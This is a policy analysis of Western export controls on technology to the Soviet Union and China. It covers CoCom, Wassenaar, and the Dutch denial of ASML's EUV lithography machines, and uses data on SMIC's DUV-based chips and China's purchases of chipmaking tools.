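CoCom's members had no legal duty to obey it, but they had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow rules adopted unanimously, which each government applied through its own law. In a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that anyone ever wrote the agreement down (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979). Secrecy helped governments whose parliaments might have refused to ratify an embargo. As late as 1984, the committee was not listed in the Paris phone directory and its office had no nameplate (Kempe and Lachica, *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, 1984).

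American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Through the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

The committee kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed to ban sales of some of these items, limit the quantities of others, and sell the rest only if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

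A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, which any other member could block. In 1977, CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31, so in practice the veto was mostly American. The low refusal rate may overstate how lax the system was, because governments often did not submit their most contentious sales to the committee. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than prices. The United States was the strictest member but also made nearly half the requests, mainly because its firms led in computers.

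### What the embargo achieved

The few estimates of CoCom's effect are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. This wording does not specify how much of that lead would have existed without the controls.

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell, began working for French intelligence. He supplied 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, according to *The Farewell Dossier* (Weiss, 2008). The Pentagon used these documents to produce a more pessimistic estimate, that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*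 (1985) attributes most Soviet progress in the field to imported equipment. Over about a decade, Soviet buyers had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough to cover every stage of production, often through dummy firms and false licence applications.

If both estimates were right, the lead collapsed by 1978 and then partly recovered, which is unlikely. Mountain and the later analysts were probably measuring different things. Both estimates also came from a department that had to show that controls worked and, later, that they needed tightening. Smuggling was not the only reason the lead shrank. Some of the 2,500 machines were not subject to export controls, and before 1980 the Soviet Union could lawfully buy hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, so better policing would not have stopped those sales.

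The economist Philip Hanson, in a 1981 study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, *Texas National Security Review*, 2025) quotes that verdict but puts more weight on the Soviet economy itself. Factory managers who adopted a new process risked missing their output quotas. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. One group of British exporters had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns.

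CoCom failed to keep many of the items on its lists from the Soviet Union, but it plausibly delayed the Soviets. It also coincided with a lasting Western lead. In 1988 the Pentagon still rated the United States equal or superior to the Soviet Union in 25 of 31 major weapons systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg: a firm sells

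In 1980 Soviet buyers wanted machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. No firm in a CoCom country could lawfully sell them this equipment. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, had refused such requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* lists four milling machines, dated April 1981. They stood two storeys high, controlled nine axes of movement at once and cost $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, made the computer controls.

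Toshiba Machine eventually shipped eight machines. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the company told Japanese inspectors that the machines were simple hole-borers and changed a model number to match. When Soviet officials visited the plant, engineers showed them the basic functions during working hours and the rest once the building was empty. An employee of a trading company that had helped with the sale later reported it to the authorities, but the trade ministry's first inquiry failed because the executives all told the same story.

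The United States learned of the sale only in 1987. The Pentagon put the cost of undoing the damage at $1 billion or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. By that estimate, the navies of the whole alliance bore a cost more than fifty times the $17 million that Toshiba Machine and its partners kept. Even if the estimate is inflated, the incentives were badly lopsided. A firm that believes a competitor is already selling also expects that refusing would lose it the contract without protecting anyone.

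Punishment was slow and partial. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in March 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the main sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the arrests. Norwegian investigators found that Kongsberg had also sold controls to firms elsewhere in Europe that fitted them to their own milling equipment and sent most of it to the Soviet Union. Members of Congress proposed barring all Toshiba imports for at least two years. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions and instead pressed Japan and Norway to strengthen their licensing and enforcement, which both agreed to do.

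### The 1982 pipeline: the leader overreaches

The pipeline dispute was more dangerous to the coalition because the governments themselves disagreed. West European firms had contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would give Moscow hard currency and leverage over Europe.

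When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States suspended licences for American oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The allies had five hours' warning, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019). On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The ban even covered goods that European firms made from technical data received years earlier, much as the foreign direct product rule now covers foreign-made chips.

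These controls did not enforce a CoCom decision, since the committee's rules allowed the export of such equipment. The administration had relied on its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers, as the European Community (1982) pointed out in a formal protest. The Community called the controls unlawful under international law and argued that goods and technology "do not have any nationality".

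European firms nevertheless began to comply, because they had more to lose in the American market. Margaret Thatcher objected in Parliament at the end of July, other leaders followed, and their governments stopped the firms from complying by formally ordering them to honour the contracts. France threatened to requisition the factory of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of an American company, and fill the order itself. Washington banned the offending firms from American trade, which also hurt American companies that did business with them, and Congress began to consider reversing the ban.

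European governments also resented America's own sales to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales there and refused to restore it. He had also asked Japan to stop Komatsu, a machinery maker, from selling pipelayers to the Soviet Union. Ten days after Japan's prime minister agreed, the US Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor Caterpillar to make the same sale.

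Reagan dropped the pipeline sanctions on 13 November. European firms signed another $1.5 billion in contracts with the Soviet Union over the next six months. CoCom survived, and its members completed a review of the control lists by 1985, according to the National Academies.

Both episodes help show how far American law can substitute for allied consent. An allied government that shares the aim of a control can repair a breach like Toshiba's by tightening its own enforcement. If the government rejects the aim, the United States can still deter that country's firms from trading, but only until their government orders them to continue. Present disputes with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools have not reached that point.

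### From the Soviet Union to China

Lind and Mastanduno argue from this history that control lists grow, that longer lists are harder to enforce, and that weak enforcement sets partners against each other. They expect each problem to be worse with China.

Lists grow, in their account, because civilian technology feeds military power, because governments use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and because politicians attack officials for controlling too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that almost anyone could buy in a shop. But the longer record fits the claim only in part. The figures compiled by the Office of Technology Assessment show the number of embargoed items changing as follows:

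| Date | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled around the start of the Korean War, then fell by more than half in six years and never regained its peak in this period. A count of entries is a crude measure, since a single entry for computers covers more trade as computers spread. Even so, lists seem to expand when fear of the target rises, and they can contract when it fades or when allies push back. American controls on China have mostly expanded since 2022, but some have been reversed. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted an Nvidia chip and chip-design software, and by August it had allowed both again, reportedly in exchange for Chinese minerals.

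The argument about enforcement has better support. CoCom exceptions multiplied during the détente of the 1970s, when governments wanted the trade. The United States accepted a weaker embargo to keep its partners' cooperation, and it has done the same with waivers for South Korean and Taiwanese chip factories in China.

Several conditions for cooperation between partners are clearly worse now than under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate against all of them. CoCom's members also belonged to military alliances organised against the Soviet Union, while China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands, where ASML is based. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but the United States now negotiates with one government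 at a time. After the American controls of 2022, Chinese firms stockpiled machines and chemicals before the allies acted.

Today's coalition has the advantage over CoCom in the supply of technology. Supply is more concentrated now than it was then, though Lind and Mastanduno treat it as highly concentrated in both periods. CoCom tried to control whole categories such as metalworking machinery, chemicals and computers, many of which had several makers. Sweden and Switzerland, which never joined, were major alternative sources for some of these goods. The most advanced chips all need ASML's machines, so there are far fewer governments to persuade, though losing one would do far more damage. In 2019 Nephew found European governments less willing to defy American sanctions than they had been in 1982, but warned that this deference might not last.

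China's ability to absorb technology is the hardest difference to weigh. Soviet factories often wasted what they acquired, while Chinese firms have mastered one imported technology after another and now supply about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Lind and Mastanduno infer that controls will achieve less against China. That seems right about how long controls work, because a capable target replaces what it has lost sooner. But each denied item also matters more, because a skilled manufacturer loses more output without a machine than a factory that would have used it badly. For the same reason, each smuggled machine does the coalition more harm. The batteries are also imperfect evidence, since Chinese firms built that industry without a coalition trying to deny them its essential equipment.

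Some former officials and analysts want a new CoCom. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a formal arrangement among "techno-democracies" aimed at China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno count the lack of an institution among the present coalition's weaknesses, but they advise against a new CoCom because states such as South Korea might refuse to join if membership meant openly choosing a side. CoCom managed this problem through secrecy, which would be much harder to maintain around controls that listed companies must explain to their shareholders.

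### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their restrictions in place in the meantime, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They agreed in December 1995, and the new body started in 1996 with 33 states, including Russia, CoCom's former target. It was meant for a world without great-power rivalry, in which the likely offenders were states such as Iran and North Korea.

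Under CoCom, any member could block another member's sale of a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement kept the unanimity rule for adding items to the list, but each government decides for itself whether to sell them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the Wassenaar list, yet no member has to withhold them from China, so a coalition that wanted to deny them had to obtain that decision directly from the Dutch government.

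Even the lists have been difficult to extend since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The arrangement requires unanimity, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that Russian vetoes have blocked several additions and that a growing number of states and the European Union have adopted controls outside the arrangement. Expelling Russia is unrealistic because Russia would have to vote for its own removal, according to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024). Members can still use the arrangement's technical language in their national controls, but they then lose the assurance that other suppliers will do the same.

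Wassenaar had 42 members in 2026, and China was still not one of them. Its December 2025 meeting updated control list entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). None of the changes the chair singled out concerned AI chips or the machines that make them. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the next annual meeting was due in Vienna that December. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, described the control lists as a public good that any country may use and said that the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries.

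## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: a machine only one allied firm makes

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so the Dutch government decides whether China gets them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel buy the machines for around $250 million each. ASML relies on suppliers that are almost as hard to replace. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. No other AI control starts from a supply this concentrated, so this case shows how much a coalition can gain by completely denying a single input.

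### How the machine works

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist. The finest line it can print depends on the Rayleigh criterion, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

where CD is the width of the line, λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10. Engineers usually quote the pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. It is twice the line width, so the limits are about 71 nanometres for DUV and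 20 for EUV.

Light of such a short wavelength is very hard to make and handle. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which produces plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma emits the light. Because air and glass absorb it, the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even very good mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection, so less than 3 percent is left after ten. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, but the tin also dirties the mirrors, which take months to make.

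A commercial machine must also keep its parts aligned to within a few nanometres and run day and night for years. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. A competitor can take an old machine apart and learn what each component does, but it must then make mirrors as good as Zeiss's, which takes much more than knowing the design.

### A licence that lapsed

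In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but a Commerce Department audit found that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, the threshold for applying US export controls under the de minimis rule, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The administration therefore had to rely on persuasion. Defence officials from the two countries met in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology.

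The licence had expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, says that Washington had persuaded Rutte before the expiry date, while Reuters places the decision shortly after the July visit. The government announced no ban at the time and declined to discuss individual cases, which probably helped it avoid an open quarrel with Beijing.

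The Netherlands gave up little by agreeing. ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, so it had no EUV business there to close down. The lost sale was worth $150 million, and ASML expected its Chinese revenue to grow in 2020 anyway, because it could still ship older machines. The Dutch government also knew that no other firm could take the order. CoCom's members often lacked that assurance, as in the Toshiba case. Even so, the United States had to lobby at the highest levels for months to stop the sale of one machine.

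An EUV machine is also hard to smuggle because it weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML rejected this outright and that the Commerce Department published no evidence. A Chinese news report, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (凤凰网, 2026), says ASML also supplied a list of its machines, which showed 314 in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China. On the public evidence, export controls have kept all complete EUV machines out of China.

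### Printing one layer in several steps

Without EUV, a chipmaker can still print lines closer together than 71 nanometres by building up a layer in stages, a method called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the DUV machine exposes every second line, the factory etches those lines, and the machine then exposes the ones in between. In another version, which relies more on chemistry, the factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each line printed. Doing this twice leaves four, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The machine still has to make extra exposures to cut the lines to length. SemiAnalysis describes this technique as generally the furthest that a generation of DUV machines can economically go.

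Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment or a defect. Suppose a chip has 40 layers, ten of them too fine for a single DUV exposure, and that each of those ten takes four exposures. A wafer then needs 30 + (10 × 4) = 70 exposures instead of 40, so the same machines finish 43 percent fewer wafers. Suppose also that each of the 30 extra exposures, with the etching that goes with it, spoils a fixed share of the chips that are still good. The losses compound:

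| Chips spoiled by each extra exposure | Chips that survive all 30 | Good chips per machine-hour, relative to single exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 49% |
| 1% | 74% | 42% |
| 2% | 55% | 31% |

Defects ruin a greater share of large chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random and each ruins the chip it lands on, steps that leave 74 percent of small chips usable leave only 22 percent (0.74 to the fifth power) of chips five times as large usable. Huawei's latest phone processor measures about 140 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips are more than five times that size. Designers recover some of the loss by selling chips with their faulty sections switched off.

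The example slightly overstates EUV's advantage because it assumes that all exposures take the same time and ignores the price of the machines. According to SemiWiki, a chip industry site, two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half as much energy, and even four use just under 85 percent as much energy. If so, the main drawbacks of DUV are its lower yield and its limits at still finer pitches. Yield problems can be serious even for a company with free access to Western equipment. TechPowerUp notes that Intel tried quadruple patterning in its first 10-nanometre chips and suffered a series of delays.

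### What SMIC has made without EUV

SMIC was shipping chips from its first 7-nanometre process, N+1, by 2022. Chips from a second version, N+2, went into Huawei's phones in late 2023, and a third, N+3, produces the Kirin 9030 processor in the Mate 80 Pro. SMIC makes these chips with DUV machines, some of which have been under Dutch export restrictions since 2023.

Process names such as "7-nanometre" are marketing labels, so analysts cut chips open and measure their features. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a report from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, found that the finest metal lines in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. Double patterning would reduce the DUV limit of 71 nanometres to only about 36, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning for these lines. The transistor fins appear to be made the same way, by dividing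 a printed pitch of 128 nanometres by four.

N+3 packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, according to 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown. N6 is an improved 7-nanometre process that TSMC has used since 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The Kirin performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier and uses a lot of power. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs, so lithography does not explain all of it.

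The share of SMIC's chips that work is much less certain. The company does not publish yields, and a teardown cannot measure them because only chips that pass testing are sold. TrendForce, citing the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that multi-patterning "significantly lowers yields" but gives no number. The teardown found slanted walls in the finest metal trenches, which suggests that SMIC has little margin for error. Any precise yield figure is suspect, but small changes in the loss per exposure can greatly affect output. In the example above, cutting that loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would raise output by more than half without any new machines.

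SMIC may be able to go further. The teardown outlines a possible N+4 with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the level of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and an N+5 with about 164 million. Zeiss's chief executive, Frank Rohmund, also believes that DUV can produce some 5-nanometre-class designs, according to Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry so that it depends less on shrinking them. But more layers would need quadruple patterning at each step, and experts cited in Stokel-Walker's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (2026) doubt that further advances would be economically viable.

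China's government may accept low yields. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that even a low-yield domestic 7-nanometre-class chip is better than none. SMIC has also licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, so China no longer depends on one company to make advanced chips without EUV. So far, denying China EUV machines has made advanced chips more expensive for it but has not stopped it from obtaining them.

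### China's own EUV machine

China is also trying to build the machine. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing two people familiar with the project, that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the team had struggled to obtain any comparable to Zeiss's.

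The project shows that a control on whole machines can leave parts and expertise available. Its engineers salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. They also used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. China has recruited chip experts abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, and export licensing does little to stop a retired engineer from taking a job.

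Little further progress was visible by late 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had still produced no chips. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made and promised to bring to market in three to five years. Its output is 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's first machines for volume production had about 250. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says such announcements may be meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile.

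ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV had left China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). The available dates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events:

| Basis | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal, reported by Reuters | working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
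| People close to the project, reported by Reuters | working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex's promise | light source on the market | 2029–2031 |
| Experts cited by Jo | viable lithography machine | probably after 2036 |
| Fouquet's gap, if closing it takes as long | chips at today's leading edge | 2036–2041 |
| ASML's own pace, 18 years from prototype | first commercial chips | 2043 |

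The first three rows do not concern volume production. China will probably move faster than ASML did, since it knows the method works and can learn from ASML's old parts and former staff. If it takes half as long, its first commercial chips would come in about 2034.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. But in July, ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) and Reuters reported that a Chinese company had already started producing them. The reports are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Scale will also matter for EUV. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, so a first working Chinese machine would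 still leave Chinese foundries with far less capacity than their foreign rivals.

### What the delay has cost each side

Denying China EUV machines has very probably held it back by at least a chip generation. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which uses EUV. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and five years later SMIC's best process was still less dense than the one Huawei had lost. Only part of that lag comes from lacking EUV, since SMIC did not begin making 14-nanometre chips in volume until 2019. One EUV machine would not have made SMIC equal to TSMC, but it would have given SMIC's engineers years of practice. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's output of advanced chips.

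IO+ (2025), a Dutch technology site, stresses the opposite effect, calling the blockade a catalyst for China's programme. The timing fits, because China's recruitment drive began in the year the licence lapsed. But the United States also put Huawei on the Entity List that year, and China was already spending tens of billions of dollars on catching up in chipmaking, a national priority. The denial probably turned a general ambition into a crash programme. Fouquet argues that selling China equipment more than a decade behind the frontier preserves the gap and weakens China's incentive to close it, and notes that ASML held nearly all of China's lithography market for almost 30 years. ASML profits from those sales, and his argument supports selling DUV machines, not EUV.

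Both effects can be real, and their balance depends on how long the delay lasts. If China reaches volume production in 2035, the denial will have kept EUV out of its factories for about 16 years, but it will also have led to a second supplier that the coalition does not control. For a government that cares most about who has AI compute in the late 2020s, that looks like a good trade-off. The Netherlands has less reason to think so, because the new supplier would compete with its most valuable listed company.

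## Other chipmaking tools: the 2023 arrangement and the MATCH Act

Besides the machines that print circuit patterns, a chip factory needs hundreds of others to deposit and etch thin films, clean and polish wafers, and look for faults. American, Japanese and Dutch companies make nearly all the best ones. To keep them from China, the three governments have to block the same sales at about the same time, whereas the Netherlands was able to block EUV lithography by itself. They have partly done so since 2023, and in December 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, to make Japan and the Netherlands go further.

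### Three sets of rules

The American controls of 7 October 2022 mainly targeted Chinese chip factories. Suppliers under US jurisdiction needed a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese plant that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. American engineers also needed a licence to work in such plants, and toolmakers soon pulled staff out.

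The largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, worried that foreign competitors would take their customers. Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan and the Netherlands then wrote their own rules.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
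| Main coverage | almost any item under US jurisdiction bound for an advanced Chinese plant | 23 types of tool for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection | ASML's better immersion DUV machines (NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools |
| Target | China | no country named; easier licensing for 42 friendly destinations | no country named |

The allies controlled particular machines, whichever factory was buying them. ASML could therefore still sell a machine just below the Dutch threshold to SMIC's most advanced factory, while Lam needed an American licence to sell the same factory even a simple etching machine. The Japanese rules covered some buyers that the American rules did not, since a listed tool needed a licence even if it was going to a factory for car chips. But the Japanese rules had no presumption of denial, so officials could grant that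 licence freely.

Japan's rules took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. ASML also had licences to keep shipping the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023.

### What the rules still allowed

The three governments spent the next two years closing gaps in their controls. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese plants by cutting the de minimis threshold for them to zero. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment to its own controls in April 2025. In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of tool and added 140 entities to the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made tools, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries.

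By 2026 two large gaps remained. The first was factories that no government had listed by name. Many of the strictest American restrictions apply only to companies or plants on the Entity List, and a Chinese group can open a new subsidiary faster than BIS can list it. It can also move advanced work into a building that officials regard as a plant for older chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that SMIC had joined a listed factory to an unlisted one with a bridge for carrying wafers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with Beijing.

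The second gap was servicing. Chipmaking tools need spare parts, software updates and recalibration for as long as they run, and the maker's own engineers usually do much of this work. The October 2022 rules stopped Americans from servicing tools at advanced Chinese plants. Dutch and Japanese engineers could mostly continue, although some of the parts they used needed licences. ASML still services its machines in China, and the MATCH Act threatens that work as well as new sales, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026).

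### Stockpiling and backfilling

China's purchases of chipmaking tools rose steeply after the American controls began. SEMI's annual figures, which include tools for foreign-owned factories in China, are:

| Year | China's tool purchases | Share of world purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% |
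| 2025 | $49.3 billion | 37% |

China spent about $51 billion more on chipmaking tools over the next three years than it would have at its 2022 rate, a difference equal to 1.8 years of purchases at that rate. Much of the extra spending was not stockpiling, because Chinese companies were also building many factories for older chips and would probably have equipped them anyway. But the timing suggests that fear of further controls played a part. China's purchases grew by 29 percent in 2023, while the world market shrank slightly.

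The toolmakers' own accounts show the same surge. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, starts its financial year in April, so its figures cover a slightly later period than the others.

| Share of sales made in China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | about 24% | about 44% | about 42% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
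| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% |

The rise in ASML's Chinese sales was not backfilling, because no American company makes competing lithography machines. ASML attributed much of the rise to old Chinese orders that it had been too busy to fill. Tokyo Electron could have taken sales from American companies, since it competes directly with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition. Its Chinese sales nearly doubled in yen over the two years, while Applied's grew by about 40 percent in dollars. A weaker yen explains part of the difference, and the rest is consistent with some backfilling. But the American companies also sold more to China, so the general surge in Chinese demand mattered more than any switch between suppliers.

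The evidence about individual customers is stronger. According to Reuters, a US House committee found in October 2025 that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. The five toolmakers' combined sales to China in 2024, nearly all of them lawful, came to $38 billion by the committee's count, 66 percent more than in 2022.

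### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

A coalition also loses control over a type of tool when Chinese companies learn to make it. Their progress is very uneven. Nobody outside the factories has good data on how often Chinese tools fail or how many chips they spoil, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Type of tool | Chinese makers | Leading foreign makers | Ability to replace imports |
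|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | ACM Research, Naura, E-Town | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam | good for most steps |
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied | good for many steps, weaker for the deepest holes in memory chips |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Applied, Ebara | fairly good |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | Applied, Lam, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | fair for common films, weak for the most precise |
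| Coating and developing resist | Kingsemi | Tokyo Electron | weak |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse | KLA, Hitachi | weak |
| Lithography | SMEE | ASML, Nikon, Canon | very weak |

Naura, the largest of these companies, doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, to almost 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion). That is small compared with China's total equipment purchases. The government is trying to increase the domestic share. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, though they were apparently willing to relax this rule for advanced lines where no Chinese tool was available.

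The cost formula from the first section shows how this affects the value of an agreement. Suppose Chinese factories spend 45 percent of their etching budget on American machines, 30 percent on Japanese ones and 25 percent on domestic ones, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 3. An American withdrawal alone makes etching 1.35 times as costly, and if Japan joins, etching becomes twice as costly. If Chinese toolmakers instead hold half the market, with 30 percent left to the Americans and 20 percent to the Japanese, the same coalition makes etching only 1.4 times as costly. Japan then gives up fewer sales by joining, but its participation also achieves much less. These market shares are invented, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. For tools in the upper half of the table, an agreement loses value with each year it takes to negotiate, while in lithography the coalition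 has more time.

### Why the allies hold back

The three countries differ partly because of their laws. EU law allows the Netherlands to add items to a national list on grounds of public security, and the Dutch government used that power in 2023. But like most allied governments, it has no close equivalent of the Entity List, so it cannot easily follow when BIS adds a Chinese factory by name. CSIS found that the law is not the only obstacle, however. Japan and the Netherlands could both list more machines now under existing law, but controls on factories and on servicing would be harder and might need new legislation.

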